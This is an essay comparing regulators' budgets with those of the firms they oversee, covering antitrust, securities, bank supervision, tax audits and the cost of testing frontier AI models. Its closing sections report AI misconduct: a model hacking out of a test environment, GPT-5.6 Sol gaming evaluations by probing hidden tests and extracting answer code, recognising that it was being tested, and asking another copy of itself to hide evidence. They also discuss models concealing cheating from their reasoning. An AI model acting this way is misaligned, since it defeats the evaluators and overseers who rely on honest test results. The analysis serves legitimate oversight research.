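Under the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, the Commission does not have to define a market or prove harm in each case. The Act instead sets duties for very large platforms, or "gatekeepers", and each company has to demonstrate that it complies. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own services above rivals' in search results or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds such as €7.5 billion in yearly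 EU turnover and 45 million monthly EU users, and the company must report these figures itself. When TikTok's owner, ByteDance, contested its gatekeeper status, an EU court rejected the challenge within a year, while the FTC spent five years on the comparable question of whether Meta was a monopolist.

The European Commission planned on about 80 staff for the Digital Markets Act, roughly a tenth of the positions at the US Antitrust Division. It named six gatekeepers in September 2023. Their duties took effect in March 2024, and the Commission opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google that month. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let it combine their personal data. Both companies appealed. The Apple and Meta investigations took 13 months, while the Google Shopping case took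 almost seven years from opening to fine.

However, the first fines came more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act in December 2020. That is about as long as the Justice Department took to get from its complaint to a remedy in the search case. The European method saves time only on later violations, and only if the duties still fit the market. Several of those duties came from earlier antitrust cases, which helped lawmakers decide what to prohibit.

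The fines were also small. Apple's was about 0.15 per cent of its yearly revenue, although the Act allows up to 10 per cent. Apple responded by changing its terms and fees, and the Commission then had to judge whether the new ones complied. Judging them takes people who understand app stores, and Apple can keep producing new versions for them to examine. Changing the burden of proof reduces the work of reaching the first decision much more than the work of supervising what follows.

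### Cases the agencies never brought

Three cases, two of them wins, are too few to establish much, and the agencies chose which cases to bring. Their record would look the same whether they passed over other cases for lack of money or for lack of evidence.

At least one big investigation appears to have ended for reasons other than money. The FTC investigated Google's search business and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The agency's lawyers had recommended suing over some of Google's practices, while its economists had advised against it, according to a staff memo that became public two years later. The Justice Department sued Google over search nearly eight years after the FTC closed its inquiry, and its case included some of the same kinds of contracts the FTC had examined.

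Other memos of this kind would be the best evidence on whether money determines which cases go ahead. For each serious investigation it closes, an agency could record how strong its staff thought the evidence was, what a trial would have cost and why it stopped. An auditor could then compare cases of similar strength. If budgets are the constraint, the auditor should find that agencies dropped strong cases against the richest companies more often than equally strong cases against smaller ones, and recorded cost as the reason.

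Researchers could also compare how many large cases states brought before and after expanding their antitrust offices, using states that did not expand as a control. They would need to allow for the likelihood that the states most eager to bring cases expanded first. If the new staff mostly join cases that other states would have brought anyway, something other than a lack of staff explains the shortage of cases.

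## What an extra dollar of enforcement budget buys

Three antitrust verdicts can't show what a larger budget would have achieved, but economists have measured the effects of extra enforcement on thousands of banks, factories, workplaces and taxpayers. Most of these studies estimate a marginal return, meaning the effect of one more unit of budget or one more inspection. A regulator can have a high marginal return and still be far poorer than the firms it oversees, so the studies bear only indirectly on resource parity.

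The returns on enforcement spending are hard to measure mainly because governments spend more where there is more wrongdoing. If an agency hires staff because fraud is rising, staff numbers and fraud will rise together, and enforcement will seem to do no good. *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) cites a 1988 review of research on policing in which 18 of 22 studies found no sign that more police deterred crime. The reliability of a study of enforcement budgets therefore depends mostly on why the budget changed.

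### Comparisons between countries

The weakest designs compare countries at a single point in time. For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares to the public. They used the answers to score each country on how much companies had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses from a misleading prospectus, and how much formal power the securities regulator had. A country scored highest on ease of recovery if investors had to prove only that the prospectus was misleading, and lowest if they had to prove intent or gross negligence.

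Countries with stronger disclosure rules had more developed stock markets on all seven of the study's measures. Moving from Dutch to American disclosure rules was associated with an increase in the value of shares held by outside investors equal to 27 per cent of GDP. The association was almost as strong for rules that made liability suits easier. The regulator's powers were linked to only two of the seven measures, and a similar increase in those powers was associated with a rise in the value of outsiders' shares equal to 15 per cent of GDP. If this result holds, it is direct statistical support for the view that disclosure duties and liability can achieve much of what a well-funded regulator would.

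However, the index of powers did not include funding, so a regulator with broad legal powers and three employees would have scored as well as the SEC. The result was also fragile, because an earlier draft, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer's *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2002), had concluded that public enforcement benefited markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies.

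*Public and private enforcement of securities laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) measures enforcement by regulators' resources instead of their legal powers, using securities staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of GDP. The main sample had staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. Resources were significantly related to the size of the stock market in 14 of 16 tests, while the index of legal powers was significant in only 3 of 12.

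Legal powers and budget disagree as measures for France, which scored well above average for legal powers but whose regulator's budget was about $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, roughly a third of the average. Jackson and Roe also found that the two best-known indices of regulators' powers were slightly negatively correlated, so at least one of them was probably a poor measure of a regulator's strength.

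When Jackson and Roe added disclosure and liability to the comparison, staffing remained significant in 19 of 20 tests. Disclosure often remained significant too, but liability rarely did, and its effect was sometimes negative. Disclosure rules are therefore the only legal substitute for money that does well in both papers. Jackson and Roe doubt that disclosure is a substitute, since companies' reports are reliable partly because agencies such as the SEC punish false ones.

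Neither paper can establish cause and effect. A country with a large stock market has more investors who want protection and more money to pay for it, and Jackson and Roe think causation runs both ways. Their results also weakened when they reduced the influence of unusual countries.

*Does Public Enforcement Work?* (Jackson and Zhang, 2024) reviews the research that followed. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jackson and Zhang concede that comparing many countries is a poor way to establish causality, but argue that newer studies with better data have shown that enforcement affects markets. Jackson took part in the dispute he is reviewing, so the newer studies matter more than his verdict on them.

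### The SEC's budget over time

Lohse and colleagues avoided comparing countries by following one agency, the SEC, from 1946 to 2010. They took its budget and enforcement figures from its annual reports, adjusted the budget for inflation and removed its long-term growth. They then modeled each year's budget and each year's change in the number of cases as depending on both measures in the previous two years, to check whether budget changes came before changes in cases or the other way round.

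When the SEC's budget rose by one standard deviation, a typical departure from its trend, injunctions (court orders the SEC uses to stop continuing violations) fell by 11 per cent within five years and 14 per cent within ten. The number of investigations rose. Lohse and colleagues conclude that companies saw a more active SEC and broke the rules less often.

Lohse and colleagues' data can't rule out that a better-funded SEC took on fewer but more difficult cases, which would also mean more investigation and fewer injunctions. They did check whether the agency was replacing injunctions with administrative proceedings, which it brings before its own judges. The two kinds of case together fell by 9 per cent in five years and 13 per cent in ten, so substitution doesn't explain the decline. But nobody can count the violations that the SEC didn't find, so the decline could mean that it deterred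 more frauds or that it missed more.

A 2007 reorganisation of the SEC allows a better comparison. That April, the SEC gave regional status to its six district offices, which five regional offices had supervised until then. The upgraded offices received larger budgets, hired staff and opened more cases. David Weber, Nina Xu and Kangkang Zhang report in *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that companies near these offices manipulated their reported earnings less, compared with companies elsewhere, but also spent less on research and development and innovated less.

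Most budget studies leave out this kind of drawback. Weber and colleagues found that risk-taking fell mostly where managers had more reason to worry about their careers. They suggest that managers had been using flexible accounting to protect themselves against bad luck, and avoided risky projects once they lost that flexibility. The upgraded offices gained independence as well as money, though, so the study can't separate their effects. The financial crisis also began soon after the change and may have affected some regions more than others.

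### What happened when bank supervisors left

In September 1983 a US banking regulator accidentally removed most of its supervisors from one region. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. Its superiors in Washington approved a move to Dallas for better transport links. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. Those two divided almost 500 thrifts in five states between them, when a normal load a few years later was three thrifts per supervisor.

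*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, which operated under the same federal rules. By the end of 1985, the share of risky property investments in assets had risen by about 7 percentage points more at the thrifts that had lost their supervisors than at the others. Over the whole period, their assets grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. The average American thrift then had tangible capital of less than 1 per cent of its assets, so losing a seventh of the extra investments would have wiped out that capital.

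The thrifts still had to file financial reports, which showed their capital rising by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the rise came from accounting devices such as deferred losses, and by one of their estimates, core capital fell by about 1 percentage point. This is good evidence against relying on disclosure duties without enough people to examine what firms disclose.

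Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the extra risk-taking, although the district included the oil-producing states of Texas and Louisiana. Thrifts in Arkansas, which was in the same district but produced little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Commercial banks in the affected states, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. The extra risk-taking also stopped when other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign in early 1986, even though the visitors knew little about the thrifts they were inspecting.

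Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's deposit insurance fund. They call the calculation naive because it assumes the same link between risk and failure in this district as in others. Even so, keeping the 37 employees for two years at $100,000 each per year, a generous figure then, would have cost $7.4 million, less than one seven-hundredth of the estimated loss.

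That comparison measures the value of having a supervision division at all. Doubling the division's staff before the move would not necessarily have saved another $5.4 billion. Two people were far too few to supervise 500 thrifts effectively, and the first few people an agency hires are probably worth much more than the next few.

### What more supervision adds at different banks

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021), a study of the Federal Reserve, is more informative about agencies that are already working normally. It uses records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent supervising each bank holding company. Supervisors spend more time at troubled banks, so a simple comparison shows little benefit from supervision. The study therefore uses differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention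 when others in the same Federal Reserve district need more, and supervisors examine some small, healthy banks only every second year.

Doubling the hours spent on a bank reduced its chance of severe distress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. The effect was close to zero at the safest banks and about 8 points at banks with one of the three worst ratings. The estimates are more reliable for small changes than for a doubling. The same method gives a reduction of about 1 percentage point in the chance of outright failure, which is impossible for an average bank because only about 0.5 per cent failed each year.

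More supervision doesn't always reduce growth. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not the largest in theirs. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans and were less volatile, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable. In contrast, research spending fell near the SEC's upgraded offices. The results may differ because a bank's risky loans are less valuable to society than a company's risky research.

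The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about 50 per cent after the financial crisis. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10 per cent lower if the agency had had its 2014 resources in 2007. But the agency also shifted its attention towards large banks, and risk fell at those banks but rose by more at small ones. A regulator might reasonably accept this, since the failure of a large bank does more damage, but it means the Federal Reserve was short of staff even after the expansion.

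Kandrac and Schlusche, however, mention a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient they were, so an agency could hire many more examiners without becoming stricter. The three studies that found benefits from bank supervision all have authors from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve has an interest in showing that supervision works, although it published estimates that reflect poorly on how it used its own staff.

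### Random inspections and tax audits

Regulators sometimes choose whom to inspect at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of inspections without the bias that arises when inspectors go where the trouble is. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 that it could have inspected but did not. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

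Random inspections worked much less well in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly better. The regulator was already targeting its inspections well. It might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The extra random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own targeted visits.

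Duflo and colleagues estimated from the experiment that the extra inspections would have reduced pollution three times as much if the regulator had chosen where to send the inspectors instead of sending them at random. Taking away inspectors' discretion is a common remedy for favouritism or corruption, but in this case it lost most of the reduction in pollution that the extra inspections could have achieved.

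California's inspectors may have done better partly because their lottery covered only dangerous industries, so their inspections were already partly targeted. Neither experiment measures how much a regulator would gain from extra inspectors it could send wherever it chose. The effect of an inspection also depends on what happens afterwards, because a plant that expects no penalty has little reason to install expensive equipment, however often inspectors come.

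Tax agencies can compare the cost of an audit directly with the money it brings in. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues, 2025) examined US Internal Revenue Service audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. The average audit initially brought in $2.17 for every dollar it cost, and audits of the top 0.1 per cent of taxpayers brought in $6.30. The extra tax that audited people paid in later years was worth at least three times the initial revenue. Including this effect, a dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income returned more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half.

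The number of audits fell by 40 per cent over the period, and the economists used this decline to estimate what the missing audits would have brought in. These marginal audits would have had a higher return than the average audit, largely because each would have cost less. The IRS could therefore have hired many more auditors before the extra revenue only just covered their cost. At the Gujarat regulator, by contrast, the average inspection was useful but an additional random one was not.

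### How targeting changes the return

Extra enforcement produced the largest gains at thrifts that had almost no supervision, at weak banks and among the richest taxpayers, and the smallest at safe banks and randomly chosen factories. An agency that can move staff to where they do the most good could therefore get part of the return on a larger budget without one. Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors already spent more than three times as many hours on banks with the two worst ratings as on those with the best. But supervisors still gave risky banks less weight than the chance of preventing distress would justify, which reduced their response to risk by about 30 per cent.

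Better targeting has limits. Supervisors have to visit some safe banks to find out whether they are still safe, and a regulator that never looks at small firms gives them little reason to obey the rules. An agency can also waste information about where the worst violations are, as the SEC did with the complaints about Madoff. And once the agency has dealt with the most obvious violators, choosing its next targets will be harder and its returns will probably fall.

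The gains in these studies also depend on the kind of work the staff do. Most of that work was inspection and auditing, which an agency can repeat thousands of times. None of the studies measured the return on a larger legal budget for a single large lawsuit, although complaints about being outspent most often concern such cases.

### Why high returns don't show that parity is necessary

In all these studies the regulator's resources changed, but none measured what the firms spent in response. They support the claim that more money often helps, but not that a regulator needs as much money as the firms, or even that it has to keep pace as the firms grow richer.

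A more general version of the contest model described earlier makes the difference clear. Let *r* and *f* again be the regulator's and the firm's spending, and suppose that

ln(odds of success) = a + m ln r − n ln f

Here *a* stands for the regulator's legal powers and evidence, *m* measures how much the regulator's spending helps it, and *n* measures how much the firm's spending hurts it. The basic contest model is the special case where *a* = 0 and *m* = *n* = 1. Studies of enforcement budgets estimate something like *m*, but the argument about parity depends at least as much on *n*.

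Suppose *m* is 0.5, so quadrupling the regulator's budget doubles its odds of success. If the firm spends ten times as much as before, the regulator has to multiply its own budget by 10^(n/m) to get back to its old odds. It needs ten times its old budget if *n* is also 0.5, 58 per cent more if *n* is 0.1, and nothing extra if *n* is zero. In all three cases, quadrupling the regulator's budget would still double its odds.

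Even if *n* equals *m*, the regulator only has to maintain a constant resource ratio, which could be one to a hundred, depending on *a*. A regulator with strong legal powers and good evidence can have even odds at a ratio that would leave a weaker regulator with almost no chance.

Eisenbach and colleagues come closest to estimating *n* divided by *m*. They calculated how many more hours supervisors need to spend on a larger bank to keep its chance of distress the same as a smaller bank's. Depending on the measure of distress, the hours rise with assets raised to the power of 0.52, 0.60 or 0.76. The table applies these exponents to banks of different sizes.

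| Bank's assets, compared with a smaller bank | Hours, based on severe distress (0.52) | Hours, based on failure (0.60) | Hours, based on low profits (0.76) | Hours needed for a constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 4.0 times | 5.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 11 times | 16 times | 33 times | 100 times |

On these figures, a bank regulator needs a larger budget as its banks grow, but the budget can grow more slowly than the banks do. The last estimate is the least certain, since only the first two are significantly below 1. Assets are also a poor measure of what a bank spends on lawyers and compliance, and large banks may need less supervision for their size partly because they are less risky.

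Jackson and Roe came close to measuring a resource ratio when they divided regulators' budgets by GDP, but the budgets they compared were all far from parity with the firms' spending. Lohse and colleagues quote Jackson and Roe's figures of about $83,000 per billion dollars of GDP for the United States and $300,000 for Nigeria, or 0.008 and 0.03 per cent. Comparing such countries can show whether a small budget is better than a very small one, but not what happens when a regulator's spending approaches the firms' own, because no country has tried that.

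### A study that would test parity

To test whether the ratio matters, researchers would need to vary both sides' resources. Regulators can't randomly assign firms' spending, but changes of ownership come close to doing so. When a large company buys a small factory, the factory may keep the same machines and workers while gaining its new owner's lawyers and engineers. A safety or environmental agency could double inspection hours at randomly chosen factories in two groups, those recently bought and similar ones that had remained independent.

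If only the ratio of the agency's resources to the factory's matters, a richer owner should make ordinary inspections less effective, and extra inspection hours should make up for this only if they rise in proportion to the factory's spending. If the agency just needs enough competent inspectors, the new owner should make little difference. To test this, the agency would have to require the factories to report what they spent on lawyers and compliance, including any share of the parent company's costs.

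A richer owner might also make a factory safer, so a fall in proven violations could mean either better conditions or a better defence. A second team could measure pollution or injuries without using the results for enforcement, and the researchers could compare those measurements with the violations that survived appeal. Because buyers don't choose factories at random, including factories whose sale fell through for unrelated reasons would make the comparison fairer.

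Such a study would need about 385 cases with extra resources and 385 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the agency's success rate from 40 to 50 per cent. An agency that carries out thousands of inspections a year could run a study of that size. The Antitrust Division has tried ten complex civil cases since April 2022, and at that rate 770 trials would take about 300 years.

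## Whether evaluating a frontier model costs far less than training it

Researchers have estimated the costs of both training and testing frontier models, so we can check whether spending on testing has to keep pace with developers' spending. In 2026 the computing for a thorough test usually costs well under 1 per cent of the computing for the final training run. That share is probably rising, though, and a good test has costs besides computing.

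### What developers spend

Most published training costs refer to the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the cost of training programmes for 2026 frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Their growth rate, about 3.5 times a year since 2020, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, closer to a doubling each year.

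The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before it starts, a developer pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent of this spending. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's research computing to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

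Totals for 2026 are far larger, but they include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Testers don't need to repeat the developer's failed experiments, so the fairest comparison is with the cost of the final training run, which the calculations below assume is $500 million. Testing would look several times cheaper if it were compared with the cost of all the research computing behind a model.

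### What published tests cost

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI testing, published *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which collects the costs of well-known tests. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures how well models work as agents, using software tools and taking many steps to finish a task. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs covered nine models on nine sets of tasks and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run and about $4,400 per model.

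A single run of each task is a poor measure of an agent's reliability. In one customer-service test, performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when agents had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would have cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model, which is still only about 0.007 per cent of the cost of a $500 million training run.

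The coalition's table gives the cost of putting one model or agent through each test once. These are some of its figures:

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fix 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | answer questions that need several tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | seven AI engineering tasks of up to 8 hours | $140 to $840 |
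| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replicate 20 AI research papers | about $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from the choice of model, the software that connects it to its tools, and how much text the tester lets it process. Spending more does not reliably produce a better result. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40 per cent for $1,577 and another 42 per cent for $171. A regulator therefore needs people who know how to set up an agent, or it may pay too much and still underestimate what the model can do.

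Testers have found few ways to make tests of AI agents cheaper. The best method cuts the computing by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long piece of work whose outcome varies from one run to the next. For older tests, which ask a model thousands of separate questions, testers can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order.

Testing costs the most, relative to training, when the test itself involves training models. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, is an extreme case. Training one small model on it takes 12 hours on a single chip, but evaluating a new model design takes 80 such runs. Evaluating a language model that cost $500 million to train does not require repeated training runs like these, unless the tester wants to know whether the model can do AI research by itself. RE-Bench tests this with at most six chips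 at a time. If success on six chips does not predict success on 100,000, a realistic test would need computing power on the developer's scale.

### What happens when the token budget rises

Models process text in tokens, chunks that average somewhat less than a word in English. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may process in one attempt at a task, including those it rereads. Testers used to set modest limits because models soon got stuck, so extra tokens raised the cost but hardly changed the score.

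UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that this was no longer true of hacking tasks by late 2025. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after the budget had passed 10 million tokens.

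Because the relationship is logarithmic, later gains take far more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points each time the tokens double. Another 20 points at the same rate would take about 650 million tokens, 13 times as many. The trend has to flatten before success reaches 100 per cent, but the newest models AISI tested were still improving at the largest budgets it tried.

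AISI's *More compute, more capability* later extended the work to other fields. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering by about 25 per cent, but on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

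The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, which is a measure of difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mostly reports the 50 per cent horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI used an 80 per cent horizon for its hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models.

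Progress also looks slower on a small budget. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens. A regulator that could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

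Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person took with the fewest tokens any model needed. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

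These round numbers don't quite fit the formula AISI reports, a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, they grow at most in proportion to it. If an hour-long task took 5 million tokens, a 40-hour week would then take at most 200 million, not billions. The round numbers may be loose, or the exponent may describe how human time grows with tokens. At least one real example comes near the higher figure. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

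### The cost of one evaluation

The computing cost of an evaluation is

tasks × repeats × cost per run

Running 100 hacking tasks ten times each would take 1,000 runs, about as many as METR's standard evaluation. AISI's runs cost $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 1,000 such runs would cost $10,000.

The cost of a 1-billion-token budget depends on the price per token. AISI's average run cost $10, or 20 cents per million tokens if it used its whole allowance. Its most expensive runs cost just under $60, or about $1.20 per million on the same assumption. Both prices are far below the list price of an expensive model such as Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model that cost $15 per million input tokens. However, agents reread the same material many times, and developers often charge much less for repeated text. The last column of the table compares each evaluation with a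 $500 million training run.

| Tokens per run | Price per million tokens | Cost per run | Cost of 1,000 runs | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $0.20 | $10 | $10,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | $0.20 | $200 | $200,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 billion | $1.20 | $1,200 | $1.2 million | 0.24% |

Even the most expensive of these evaluations costs a tiny fraction of what training does, but $1.2 million is a substantial sum for a small regulator. It is about an eighth of what Congress set aside for the US government's AI testing centre in fiscal year 2026, and it covers testing only one model for one kind of danger. Testing 20 models a year for four kinds of danger would cost $96 million, slightly more than UK AISI's whole budget. At 20 cents per million tokens, it would cost $16 million.

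A sensible tester would give a billion tokens only to the tasks that needed them. If 90 of the 100 tasks needed only 50 million, the evaluation would cost $174,000 at the higher price, and all 80 evaluations would cost about $14 million. The tester would need to know in advance which tasks needed the larger budget, or stop each run once it had clearly stopped making progress. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This usually falls as the token budget rises, then climbs once the extra tokens mostly prolong failed attempts.

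Rare behaviour is more expensive to find. If a model tries to break out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would cost $30,000 if each were like AISI's average run, and $3.6 million if each used a billion tokens at the higher price.

Testers may not have to pay these bills. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations but uses free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Free tokens cost a developer less than their list price, because it can supply its own model for less than it charges customers.

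### People, laboratories and secure computers

Evaluators have to write the tasks, check that they work and measure how long they take people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and, by one estimate, cost more than $1 million, or over $310 an hour.

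This cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. At the same hourly rate, human attempts at 50 tasks that each took a month of full-time work (160 hours) would cost about $5 million, and they would take a month even if everyone worked at once. A testing body can spread the expense by using the same tasks on every developer's models, but a set of tasks stops being useful once models can do nearly all of them. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

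Evaluations also take more staff time than computer time. METR's 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Before the main runs, staff have to learn how the model behaves and choose software that brings out its abilities. Afterwards, several people review any run in which the model may have cheated. At the cost of an FTC position, about $239,000 a year, ten people doing this work would cost $2.4 million a year, far more than the computing for dozens of evaluations at AISI's average price.

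Some dangers don't show up in computer tests. To find out whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers can give laboratory work to two groups and let only one use the model. If 100 people each worked 160 hours at $50 an hour, their pay would come to $800,000, before the cost of a laboratory and its safety staff. Such a trial takes months, so the developer may well release a newer model before the results are ready.

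Testers also need secure computers, because a test of hacking ability encourages the model to hack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face, from what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. A public testing body would face the same danger with fewer security specialists, and would also have to protect any unreleased models it held from theft.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to test models, including training the people to do it, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. UK AISI's budget is consistent with that. Most of this pays for the minimum capacity needed to test models at all, but that minimum rises as models become more capable, because the tasks become longer and the security has to be better.

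### Where larger budgets run out

A test with a limited budget shows only that a model can do at least as much as it did in the test. If its success rate was still rising when the tokens ran out, the test sets no upper bound on its ability. Regulators usually want an upper bound, because they have to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer that honestly reports a low score from a small budget could still mislead them.

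The testing budget should depend on who might misuse the model. A tester interested in ordinary criminals could stop at the amount a criminal group would plausibly spend on one target, since a gang that expects to steal $10,000 has no use for an attack that costs $50,000 in tokens. That limit does not depend on the cost of training. As tokens get cheaper, the same amount buys more of them, so an attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year.

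A hostile government could spend much more than a gang, and a model working inside its developer has access to the largest budget of all. If a company lets thousands of copies work on its own systems for weeks, a 50-million-token test is weak evidence of what they could do there. This is the only setting in which a realistic budget approaches the developer's own spending. A regulator might do better to watch how the company uses the model than to try to reproduce that use.

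More tokens also don't help if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to get information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

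METR's estimate of the model's 50 per cent time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes gave a number far outside the range METR's tasks could measure. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

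A tester with ten times the computing power would have had the same trouble, because more runs would have produced more cheating. The remedy is better tasks and more reviewers. Part of the cost could rise as models become more capable, since a more capable model can find faults in a task that its designers missed. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so some of the problem may be cheap to fix.

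Behavioural tests can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of internal incidents, including one in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found the bad behaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR argues that a later model that behaved much better in tests could be more worrying if training had taught it to avoid detection. A tester needs to know what the developer rewarded during training to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its bad behaviour. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it.

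No number of runs on a finished model can settle whether it tends to misbehave. METR says that checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests don't provide. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says it gave little weight to standard tests for this tendency. It looked instead at the incentives created by the companies' training, the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and real incidents. Work of this kind takes skilled people and the developer's cooperation, but very little computing.

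### Which way the ratio is moving

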